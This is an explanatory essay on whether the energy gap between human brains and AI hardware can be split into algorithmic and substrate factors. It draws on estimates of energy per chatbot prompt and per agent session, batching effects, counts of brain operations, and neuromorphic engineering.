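# Why the energy gap between brains and silicon does not split cleanly into algorithm and hardware

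## The efficiency gap and the formula that splits it in two

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, is rated at 700 watts, and the servers and cooling around it can bring the total to about 1,500 watts per chip, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*. Brains and computers can now do much of the same work, such as answering a question in writing or fixing a fault in a program, and people have long compared how much energy each uses. Brains and computers differ in both the procedures they follow and the material they are made of, so the comparison usually leads people to ask how much of the energy gap comes from each difference. An answer would seem to tell us whether future savings will come from better software or better chips.

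Published estimates of the gap vary enormously. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, put the brain's power at less than a millionth of that of the largest supercomputer. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss put the gap at a factor of a trillion, comparing a brain's 10 watts with the 10 terawatts he thought a computer of equal capacity would need. That figure rests on a guess about how much computing a brain does. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calculated that at 25 billionths of a joule per operation, the average for computers then in use, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain.

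Both comparisons also divide watts by watts. A watt is a rate, one joule per second, so the ratio leaves out how long the job takes. A machine that draws a million times the brain's power but finishes in a millionth of the time uses the same energy.

The more useful quantity is energy per task, the joules a system uses to complete a given task to a given standard. The efficiency gap is the energy per task on silicon divided by the energy per task in the brain. A gap of 100 means silicon uses a hundred times as much energy as the brain, and a gap of 0.1 means it uses a tenth as much. Gaps vary so widely that people often give them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

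### Two terms

An algorithm is the procedure a system follows, described without reference to the material that carries it out. Long division, for example, is the same algorithm on paper and in a chip. The substrate is the physical system that carries out the procedure, such as neurons or a GPU. An operation is the step chosen as the unit for counting computation. For a GPU, this is usually the FLOP (floating-point operation), an addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a brain, it is often the synaptic event, in which one neuron passes a signal to another.

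The energy a system spends on a task equals the number of operations it performs times the average energy of each. Dividing the product for silicon by the product for the brain, and regrouping, gives:

gap = (operations per task on silicon ÷ operations per task in the brain) × (joules per operation on silicon ÷ joules per operation in the brain)

The first bracket is the algorithmic term and the second is the substrate term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer needs 10^14 operations for a task and uses 10^-11 joules per operation, while a brain needs 10^12 operations and uses 10^-12 joules per operation. The algorithmic term is then 100, the substrate term is 10 and the gap is 1,000. In orders of magnitude the terms add, two from the algorithm and one from the substrate, so software appears to account for two thirds of the gap.

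People understandably find this split attractive, since the formula is an identity. The operation counts cancel, so the two sides are equal whatever the numbers are. Each term also seems to belong to one profession. Computer scientists look for procedures with fewer steps, while chip designers try to make each step use less energy. Companies already break down efficiency gains in a similar way. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the energy of a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to fuller use of the machines, which multiply to about 32.

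Physics sets a minimum energy for certain operations. The Landauer limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information at a given temperature. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is about 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. (Sandberg's paper gives 1.3 × 10^-21, which is too low by a factor of a little over two.) At 20 watts, a system can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than the limit because it avoids erasing bits. There is no comparable limit on the number of operations that a loosely stated task, such as answering an email, requires.

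The size of the gap, though, depends on several choices that researchers must make before applying the formula.

### A chatbot prompt in seconds of brain time

The newest figure that an operator has published with its method is 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini text prompt in May 2025, from Elsworth and colleagues. Though the figure is a year and a half old, Google's sustainability pages, which cite the company's 2026 environmental report, still use it. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025, without explaining what the number included. As of September 2026, no AI company had published how its models compare in energy use, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026).

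A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so 0.24 watt-hours is 864 joules. A 20-watt brain spends that in 43 seconds.

This is a break-even time, and to turn it into a gap we need to know how long a person would take to do the same task. If the prompt asks for a fact that someone can recall in two seconds, the brain uses 40 joules and the gap is about 22. If it asks for a couple of hundred words that would take someone ten minutes to compose, the brain uses 12,000 joules and the gap is 0.07, meaning silicon uses about a fourteenth of the energy. We can't tell from Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours which case is typical. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the company's paper never precisely defines a prompt. The "median" is also unusual, because Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt, finds the model that serves the prompt in the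 middle of that ranking, and reports that model's average.

The answer also depends on what is counted. Of the 0.24 watt-hours, the AI chips use 0.14 and the processors and memory of their host machines use 0.06. Idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges in traffic use 0.02, and cooling and power conversion use another 0.02. Elsworth and colleagues also computed a narrower figure, closer to what most earlier benchmarks measured, by counting only the AI chips in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. That figure is 0.10 watt-hours, or 360 joules, which is what a brain uses in 18 seconds. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, call this "an optimistic scenario at best".

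The brain's power figure also depends on where we draw the boundary. The heart, lungs and liver keep the brain supplied, much as fans and power converters keep a chip running, and the whole adult body uses roughly 100 watts at rest.

| What counts on the silicon side | Energy per prompt | Time at 20 W (brain) | Time at 100 W (whole body) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips only, most efficient data centres | 360 J | 18 s | 3.6 s |
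| Chips, host machines, idle capacity, cooling | 864 J | 43 s | 8.6 s |

The break-even time varies by a factor of twelve across the table, even though the model and the person stay the same. Comparing like with like narrows the range to between 8.6 seconds (data centre against body) and 18 seconds (chip against brain). But many comparisons set a whole data centre against the brain alone, the pairing that most favours the brain.

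Google's wider boundary still stops at the edge of the data centre, so it leaves out the user's own device. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026) that a laptop draws about 50 watts. At that rate, reading a reply for one minute uses 3,000 joules, more than three times what the data centre used to generate it.

### Longer tasks

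Programmers and researchers now hand work to agents, programs in which a model plans, writes code, runs it, reads the results and tries again. A short chat reply therefore no longer represents how people use these systems. Hausfather analyzed logs from eight weeks of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used an estimated 150 watt-hours of electricity per prompt. That is 540,000 joules, enough to run a 20-watt brain for seven and a half hours. The logs give exact counts of tokens (words or pieces of words), but converting those counts into energy relies on published estimates, which give a range of 60 to 290 watt-hours per prompt, or 3 to 14.5 hours of brain time.

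The gap is close to one if one such prompt replaces a day of a programmer's work, and about 7.5 if it replaces an hour. A rougher calculation gives a similar result. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes about 10 million tokens for the equivalent of an eight-hour working day. At the average energy per token in Hausfather's logs, about 0.19 joules, those tokens would use about 530 watt-hours. A brain uses 160 watt-hours in eight hours, so the gap would be a little over three. This estimate is tentative because it depends heavily on the mix of tokens. In the logs, 96% of tokens came from an agent re-reading its own earlier context, which takes much less energy than processing new text.

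Hausfather is a heavy user. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, scaled published per-query figures up to the hundreds of queries in a coding session and estimated that the median session uses about 41 watt-hours, or two hours of brain time. Even without an agent, a model uses far more energy when it reasons at length before answering. Oviedo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, modelled large systems under realistic conditions and found a median of 0.31 watt-hours for a standard query and 3.91 watt-hours, or nearly twelve minutes of brain time, for one with long reasoning. The difference comes mostly from length. According to Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, the standard query has a median of 300 output tokens and the long one 5,000.

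Energy use also depends on the choice of model. Heatmap News reports outside estimates that Anthropic's and OpenAI's larger models use nearly four times as much energy as their smaller ones. A white paper that Hausfather cites finds that energy use varies by more than five orders of magnitude across AI tasks, from thousandths of a watt-hour for classifying a text to between 50 and 500 watt-hours for an agent's workflow.

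The effort a task takes a person also varies, but not in proportion to the effort it takes a machine. Sandberg notes that sorting a list of a thousand items takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. At the other extreme, Chiel and colleagues cite a calculation that mimicking a human brain in software would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The software would have to reproduce the brain's internal activity, which the brain itself carries out with no extra effort. Sandberg concludes that it is a mistake to assume a person and a machine need the same energy for the same cognitive task, because the energy depends on the level at which each one carries out the task.

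### Sharing a chip

The energy used per answer also depends on how many people are using the model at once. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory. The chip reads the weights once per step however many conversations it is serving, so batching, or serving many conversations together, spreads the energy of each read across them.

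In *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) calculates the energy needed to read the weights of a model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits each. Each step reads 35 gigabytes, which takes about 1.1 joules on the kind of memory that data-centre GPUs used in 2017. When 32 users share the step, that falls to 0.034 joules per user. Over a 300-token reply, reading the weights takes 330 joules for a lone user, which a brain uses in 16 seconds, or 10 joules for each of 32 users, which a brain uses in half a second. The energy for each user's arithmetic and for reading each user's own conversation does not shrink in the same way, so the saving on a complete answer is smaller.

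Running a model at home is the opposite case. According to Adolf, a recent Apple desktop computer uses at most 15 joules per token on a model with 27 billion weights. A 500-token answer therefore uses up to 7,500 joules, more than a brain uses in six minutes, even though the model is probably much smaller than the ones behind the big chatbots.

Batching explains part of the disagreement among published figures. Some benchmarks measure one request at a time to make models easier to compare, whereas operators process many together. Elsworth and colleagues point to two sets of measurements of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights that differ by a factor of six, at about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour. The energy per prompt would run a brain for five minutes at the first rate and 50 seconds at the second. Oviedo and colleagues find that estimates based on non-production conditions overstate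 the energy of a query by a factor of 4 to 20.

In the two-term formula, this saving appears in the joules-per-operation term, since each user's reply still takes the same number of FLOP. The substrate term for the same chip therefore depends on how busy the service is. A brain cannot split the energy it uses for upkeep among 32 people's questions.

### What to charge to the task

All the figures so far count only the energy used to produce an answer. Elsworth and colleagues leave out the energy used for training. According to Epoch AI, the final training run of Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. AI companies also use many times more computation on experiments and unreleased models than on their final runs. The share of this energy that should be attributed to one answer depends on how many answers the model gives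 before its successor replaces it.

Training a person also takes energy. Over twenty years, a brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, roughly a third of the electricity that an average American household uses in a year. Spread over a career of 80,000 working hours, this adds 44 watt-hours to the 20 that the brain uses during each hour of work. Including those twenty years therefore roughly triples the human energy use in the comparison. Counting the whole body, or the teachers, would raise it further.

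It is debatable whether a child's upbringing is the right counterpart to a model's training run. Both are periods of learning, but a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and including the energy used in that process would make the human total enormous. A model starts from random weights, but engineers designed it, and it learns from text that human brains spent energy writing. Someone deciding whether to give a model tomorrow's work can ignore the energy already spent on learning and compare only the energy needed to do the work, while someone asking what it takes to create a capable mind from scratch would have to include far more.

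### What the formula leaves open

Once someone has fixed the task, the boundary, the batch and the bill, the gap is a definite number, and the formula can in principle divide it. The silicon side is fairly easy to fill in. Epoch AI's estimate for a typical ChatGPT query works with about 10^14 FLOP and arrives at about 0.3 watt-hours, or 1,080 joules, which makes 1.1 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP. (An H100 at its rated power and peak speed would manage 7 × 10^-13. Chips in service run far below their peak, and the machinery around them uses power as well.)

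A person's brain uses 6,000 joules in five minutes on the same query, so the gap is 0.18. That figure of 6,000 joules is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, and only the product has been measured. If we assume the brain performs a thousand times as many operations, the algorithmic term falls a thousandfold, the substrate term rises a thousandfold, and the gap stays at 0.18. Sandberg writes that starting from an assumed number of operations per second "will give you any answer you want" for the energy use. The first open question is therefore whether anyone can measure the two terms separately.

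The second question is whether the two terms are independent. Reading the substrate term as the saving to expect from brain-like hardware assumes that an operation uses the same energy whichever algorithm runs. Even a single GPU gives reason to doubt this. While a language model processes a prompt, the chip performs hundreds or thousands of operations for every byte it fetches from memory. While the model generates its reply for a single user, the chip performs about one operation per byte and spends most of its time waiting for data. An operation in the second stage therefore uses far more energy than one in the first, on the same chip and with the same weights. If algorithms and substrates interact like this across the whole range from GPUs to neurons, the two terms may multiply to the right total and still not measure how much energy changing either one would save.

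## Counting operations in a brain

Engineers can count a chip's operations because the program fixes how many multiplications and additions each step takes. Nobody has a way to count the brain's operations, and both terms of the formula depend on that number. As with the ChatGPT query, a higher estimate makes the brain's hardware appear more efficient and its algorithm less efficient by the same factor, so the total gap stays the same.

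Suppose silicon uses 10^-12 joules per FLOP and the energy gap on some task is a factor of 1,000. The table shows three estimates of the brain's operations per second, each of which has defenders. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by each estimate gives the energy per operation, from which the table derives the algorithm and hardware terms.

| Brain's operations per second | Brain's joules per operation | Substrate term | Algorithmic term |
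|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 × 10^-12 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 | 50 | 20 |
| 10^17 | 2 × 10^-16 | 5,000 | 0.2 |

The brain, the chip and the task are the same in every row. In the top row, silicon uses half as much energy per operation as the brain, and wasteful software accounts for more than the whole gap. In the bottom row, the computer's program needs only a fifth as many operations as the brain, and the chip's energy use per operation accounts for more than the whole gap. Most people expect the brain to be better in both algorithm and hardware, which requires a count between 2 × 10^13 and 2 × 10^16.

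### Enough bricks for a bridge

The most thorough attempt at a count is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted the figure for forecasting when AI would match people. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

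Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the brain's mechanisms. A brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions between them. He assumed that the average neuron fires an electrical spike between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, which makes such high rates unlikely. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

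A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires, and the amount of computation this takes depends on the neuron model. If a simple threshold function applied every 10 milliseconds is adequate, the whole brain needs about 10^13 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents that cross a neuron's membrane, takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical cell, though a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough once they removed the effects of a single type of receptor. Carlsmith calculates that a seven-layer network like theirs for every neuron would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He regards 10^17 as overkill, but reports no consensus among neuroscientists on which model is adequate.

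Another method estimates the computation needed to do the job of one part of the nervous system, chosen because engineers can already reproduce that job, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's shorter account, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives two sets of figures for the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one scales by volume, mass, neurons, synapses or energy, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second. But the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more closely use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales to between 10^16 and 10^20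 for the brain. The two ranges don't overlap, mainly because the second accounts for more of what the retina does.

Carlsmith tries the same thing with vision software. An image classifier running at ten pictures a second, about the human rate, uses 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale that up to the whole brain, he guesses how much of the visual cortex works on classification and how much more computing the software would need to see as well as a person. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and they give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

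The Landauer limit caps how many bits a computer can erase per second on the brain's 20 watts. If each FLOP erased a single bit, an ideal computer could run at no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The cap falls to about 10^21 with 8-bit numbers, and to about 10^19 with today's designs for multiplier circuits. These caps don't strictly apply to the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because the brain may not be doing anything that erases bits the way a FLOP does. Several of Carlsmith's experts were nonetheless confident that the true requirement is far below the caps. He only briefly mentions his fourth method, which works from the brain's internal communication.

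None of these methods measures the minimum a computer would need. Carlsmith explains why with a bridge analogy. If the only known bridge across a river is made of 100,000 bricks, a builder can count them and learn that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do. If the bridge is made of steel instead, the builder can still ask how many bricks would do the work of the steel, but there is no clear answer to how many bricks are "equivalent" to the bridge.

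The formula's denominators require the number of operations the brain performs, whereas 10^15 FLOP/s is a budget for a computer that could stand in for the brain. Suppose we used that budget in the formula, and a programmer then found a way to match the brain with 10^13 FLOP/s. The substrate term would fall by a factor of 100 and the algorithmic term would rise by the same factor, even though the brain had not changed.

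### Counting signals

One way around the problem is to count something the brain more plainly does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that communication is much easier to estimate than computation, because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance traffic and researchers can count spikes. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. It comes from a benchmark that times how fast a supercomputer can search a huge random network by following its links, or edges. For a brain, AI Impacts counts each synapse as an edge and each spike arriving there as one traversal:

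TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

The brain has between 1.8 × 10^14 and 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, and its neurons fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range. At 20 watts, the brain uses between 3 × 10^-14 and 1.1 × 10^-12 joules per traversal. The high end is about 36 times the low end, a far narrower spread than the factor of 10,000 in Carlsmith's main range.

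To get the narrower spread, AI Impacts has to assume that following a link does the same work as a spike, and it leaves out whatever happens inside a neuron. The count must also be converted from TEPS to FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses the ratio found in a small number of supercomputers, about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 600 FLOP per edge. That puts the brain at about 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how the builders of those machines balanced processors against wiring. In an ordinary artificial neural network, passing one signal across one connection takes one multiplication and one addition. At 2 FLOP per edge, the estimate for the brain falls to between 4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100, a GPU capable of about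 10^14 FLOP/s, and found the brain comparable or inferior, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16, with a range from 10^15 to 10^17, and says that how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that simulating a human brain with five electrical compartments per neuron would take a cluster close in capability to Colossus, the data centre xAI built to train its models.

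The highest recent count is the least suitable for the formula. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and its second method gives 6.24 × 10^18. The first range assumes that every neuron fires as fast as it physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Lennie calculated that an average of 13 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole body uses. The brain's 20 watts support about one spike per neuron per second, so dividing that power by a count that assumes maximum firing gives an energy per operation that no neuron achieves. In the example above, a count of 1.72 × 10^18 would put the substrate term at 86,000.

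### The silicon side moves too

The example took 10^-12 joules per FLOP as given, but that number depends on how long the numbers are. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs list a peak of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^21 with 4-bit numbers. Dividing the power by the speed gives 6.3 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP at 16 bits and 5 × 10^-14 at 4 bits, a difference of 12.5 times on the same chips. Keeping the gap at 1,000, the terms become:

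| Brain's operations per second | Substrate term, 16-bit | Algorithmic term, 16-bit | Substrate term, 4-bit | Algorithmic term, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.31 | 3,200 | 0.025 | 40,000 |
| 10^15 | 31 | 32 | 2.5 | 400 |
| 10^17 | 3,100 | 0.32 | 250 | 4 |

In the middle row, the gap splits evenly between algorithm and hardware at 16 bits, but at 4 bits almost all of it is algorithmic. The gap is held fixed, so the 4-bit machine uses the same total energy and performs 12.5 times as many operations. If a programmer instead converts a 16-bit program to 4 bits, and it still does the task equally well with the same number of FLOP, the gap falls from 1,000 to 80 and the algorithmic term does not change. Under the formula, the whole saving then counts as hardware, though people disagree about whether precision belongs to the hardware or the algorithm, since the program has to tolerate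 the shorter numbers.

These are also peak speeds. The estimate for a typical ChatGPT query works out to 1.1 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP in actual use, about 220 times the 4-bit figure for Rubin.

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares brains with silicon by treating one synaptic event as one operation. A brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes a second performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in the comparison fall below the lower figure, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. Rubin's specifications work out at 1.6 trillion FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers, so by this count the brain is 2 to 22 times as efficient. With 4-bit numbers, Rubin reaches 20 trillion and the brain is 0.2 to 1.8 times as efficient, so it may have no advantage. The 4-bit comparison may be fairer, because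 measurements suggest that a synapse stores about 4.7 bits.

### Is a synaptic event a multiply-add?

Olin-Ammentorp describes equating a synapse with a multiplication as "undoubtedly reductive", and even people willing to make the comparison disagree about how many operations to count. Carlsmith's low figure is a single addition. No multiplication is needed because a spike either arrives or doesn't, and the synapse adds its weight (the strength of its effect on the next neuron) or nothing. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of brains and chips, argues for one analog multiplication, or a handful of operations, because the timing of spikes can convey graded values. Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith discusses, allows 40 FLOP just to reproduce how the effect of a spike rises and fades over 20 milliseconds.

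The count also depends on whether it includes synapses where no spike has arrived. Some simulations update every synapse at every time step. At a thousand steps a second, that makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, nearly all of them for synapses that have received no spike. Carlsmith counts only the spikes, reasoning that a well-designed computer could skip the other updates. That seems fair, but it means the count for the brain assumes a computer that can skip them.

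A synapse also does jobs that a multiply-add leaves to other parts of the machine. It stores its weight where it uses it and changes that weight with experience, while a GPU fetches each weight from memory and a separate training process sets its value. The brain's 20 watts cover learning and upkeep as well as signalling. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites an estimate that about 95% of neural energy goes on communication and the rest on the counterpart of multiplying and adding. Counting only that remaining watt would cut the energy per operation by a factor of twenty, but the number of operations times the energy of each would then no longer equal the brain's total energy use, and the two terms would no longer multiply to the gap.

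### What an experiment could settle

A defender of the formula can accept all these physical differences and reply that only the function matters. If a weighted sum of a neuron's inputs predicts when it fires, then the multiplications and additions in that sum are a fair count of the neuron's operations, however complicated its chemistry. Experiments can test whether such a sum works.

Lynn (2026), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, ran such a test on recordings from living animals. For each neuron, the method looks for a small set of other neurons whose activity best predicts its own, then fits the simplest model that reproduces its relationship to each of them separately. That model is a standard artificial neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an S-shaped curve. If a neuron responded only to particular combinations of inputs, such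 as exactly one of two being active (XOR), the model would explain none of its activity. With 214 inputs, the model explained over 90% of the median neuron's variability in the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. It explained 91% with 108 inputs in the mouse visual cortex, and 62% with five inputs in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

This is good evidence that most neurons, most of the time, behave much like the units in an artificial network, but it is not enough to convert a neuron's activity into a number of operations. The hippocampal recordings divide time into windows of 0.03 seconds, too coarse to test whether the timing of single spikes matters. Lynn's algorithm also chose the inputs statistically, without a wiring diagram, so one neuron's activity may predict its neighbour's because both receive input from a third. And a recording of ordinary activity can miss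 a cell's rare behaviour. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a branch of a human neuron that responds to either of two input pathways but not to both together, an XOR-like operation inside a single cell. Its models also suggest that one such neuron can produce about 25 separate electrical events in its branches at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron.

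Even if Lynn's model is correct, it does not determine how many operations a brain performs. As an illustration, if each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain had 214 inputs, computing every weighted sum once per 0.03-second window would take about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Adding a weight only when an input fires, at one spike a second, would take about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Both procedures compute the same weighted sums, but the first uses more than 60 times as many operations.

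To settle the exchange rate, experimenters would need to record every input spike to a neuron in a working brain and drive its synapses in patterns of their choosing, including rare ones. Carlsmith's experts told him that neither is possible yet. Experimenters would also need to know how accurate a prediction has to be, which depends on what the circuit is for. For example, simple models reproduce the rhythms of a group of about 30 neurons in the crab's stomach well, but Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, points out that most of them fail to capture its smooth transitions from one rhythm to another. Testing the models only on the rhythms would miss this failure.

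The most convincing test would be to replace neurons with devices that compute a weighted sum and see whether the animal still performs its tasks. Simulating a whole nervous system comes closest to this, and the obvious candidate is *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring was mapped in 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

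If a model could successfully replace a neuron, that would show that the model's number of operations is enough, but a later model might need fewer. Researchers could still agree to use the known model that passes a stated test with the fewest operations, at a stated precision and time step. That would give the formula a definite count. However, the formula's substrate term would then compare the energy a neuron uses with the energy silicon needs to imitate it, so a model that needed fewer operations would lower the term even if the chip stayed the same.

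## Where the line between algorithm and substrate falls

Even if people agreed on how to count a brain's operations, they would still have to decide which energy savings belong to the algorithm and which to the substrate. A smaller transistor is clearly a change of substrate, and a sorting method that makes fewer comparisons is clearly a change of algorithm. But the features that people most often cite to explain the brain's efficiency, such as keeping memory beside computation or tolerating noise, are harder to classify.

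### Mead's factor of a million

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), the chip designer Carver Mead tried to work out where a computer's energy goes. A microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations a second on one watt, so each operation took about 10^-7 joules. Switching one transistor of the smallest size took about 10^-13 joules, roughly a millionth as much.

Mead broke the factor of a million into two smaller factors. About 100 came from the wires, because most of the charge that moves when a transistor switches goes into the wire attached to it. About 10,000 came from the number of transistors that switch to carry out one operation.

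Mead estimated that the brain uses 10^-16 joules per operation, assuming that its synapses handle 10^16 pulses a second on a few watts. By that count, the chip used a billion times as much energy per operation as the brain. A factor of a million came from the way engineers used transistors, and a factor of 1,000 from the transistor itself. The factor of 1,000 is probably too high, because Mead assumed that each synapse receives ten pulses a second. At Carlsmith's lower rates, a 20-watt brain uses between 2 × 10^-14 and 2 × 10^-12 joules per synaptic event, and the energy a transistor used per operation in 1990 was already within that range.

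The energy lost in wires is a physical loss, since it depends on how much charge a wire holds. Mead proposed to reduce it by making algorithms more local, so that data would travel shorter distances. Digital chips designed that way had already cut power use by a factor of 10 to 100. The two-term formula counts the wire loss in the substrate term because it raises the joules per operation, even though Mead's remedy was to change the algorithm.

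For the factor of 10,000, Mead proposed using the physics of the device to do the arithmetic. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so a single wire can replace a digital adder made of many transistors. One chip he describes, an artificial retina, links each light sensor to its neighbours through resistors. The voltage at each point settles to a weighted average of the surrounding light, and the chip outputs the difference between each sensor's reading and that average, which sharpens edges.

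Mead estimated that such chips used 10^-11 joules per operation, 10,000 times less than a digital design in the same technology. The resistors don't perform a countable sequence of additions, so his figure is for the "equivalent" of an operation and depends on a translation into digital steps, much like Carlsmith's FLOP budget for the brain. A digital computer can apply the same filter to an image, but only by a different procedure that uses explicit additions and multiplications.

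Three decades later, Mead returned to the calculation in *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022). For the chips of 2010, he put the loss from moving data at a factor of more than 1,000, and signals that left the chip used at least another 1,000 times as much energy. He still proposed making algorithms more local. He did not update his count of the transistors that switch in one operation, but cited a figure of about a million transistors per processor core for floating-point arithmetic. He also estimated that an analog chip running a network of a trillion weights could use 10,000 times less power than a digital one. Engineers had tried such analog computing only at small scale, and he warned that analog signals pick up noise at each stage and need regular restoring.

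### Software alone, hardware alone, or both

One way to classify a contested feature is to ask whether getting its energy saving would require changing the program, the chip, or both. The table applies this test to five features of the brain.

| Feature | Change only the program | Change only the chip | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory beside computation | Large saving | Large saving | More, but less than the two savings multiplied |
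| Sparse, event-driven activity | Little saving on chips built for dense arithmetic | Little saving if the program keeps every unit active | Most of the saving |
| Low precision | Less data to move, same arithmetic | Possible loss of accuracy | Most of the saving |
| Slow clocks | No saving | Full saving, but slower answers | Full saving at the old speed, if the work can run in parallel |
| Tolerance of noise | No saving | Wrong answers | The whole saving |

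The entry for memory uses figures from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers on an older type of chip takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching one such number takes 640 picojoules from a separate memory chip, but only 5 from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits. A program that fetches a weight from the separate chip for every multiplication therefore uses about 644 picojoules each time.

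If a programmer rearranges the work so that each fetched weight serves 32 multiplications, the total falls to about 24 picojoules, a 27-fold reduction. If a designer instead puts the weights in the nearby memory and leaves the program alone, the total falls to 8.7 picojoules, a 74-fold reduction. Making both changes brings it to 3.9 picojoules, a 167-fold reduction, far less than the 2,000-fold reduction that multiplying the two would give. Both changes remove the same wasted energy, so how much each one saves depends on whether the other is already in place.

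The brain's activity is sparse, meaning that most of its neurons are silent at any moment. A programmer can imitate this by setting many of a network's weights or signals to zero, but a chip built for dense matrices may multiply the zeros anyway. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) points out that sparse, asynchronous events are a poor match for the way these chips move and store data. An event-driven chip running a dense network does no better, since the network has no silent units to skip. Designers of neuromorphic chips, which borrow features from the brain, therefore usually change the program and the hardware together.

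The energy saved by low precision depends on both the program and the chip. By Dally's figures, multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2 picojoules, about 18 times less than multiplying 32-bit floating-point numbers. On a chip with only 32-bit multipliers, shortening the numbers saves energy on fetching them but not on multiplying them. A chip with only 8-bit multipliers helps if the program still works after its numbers are rounded.

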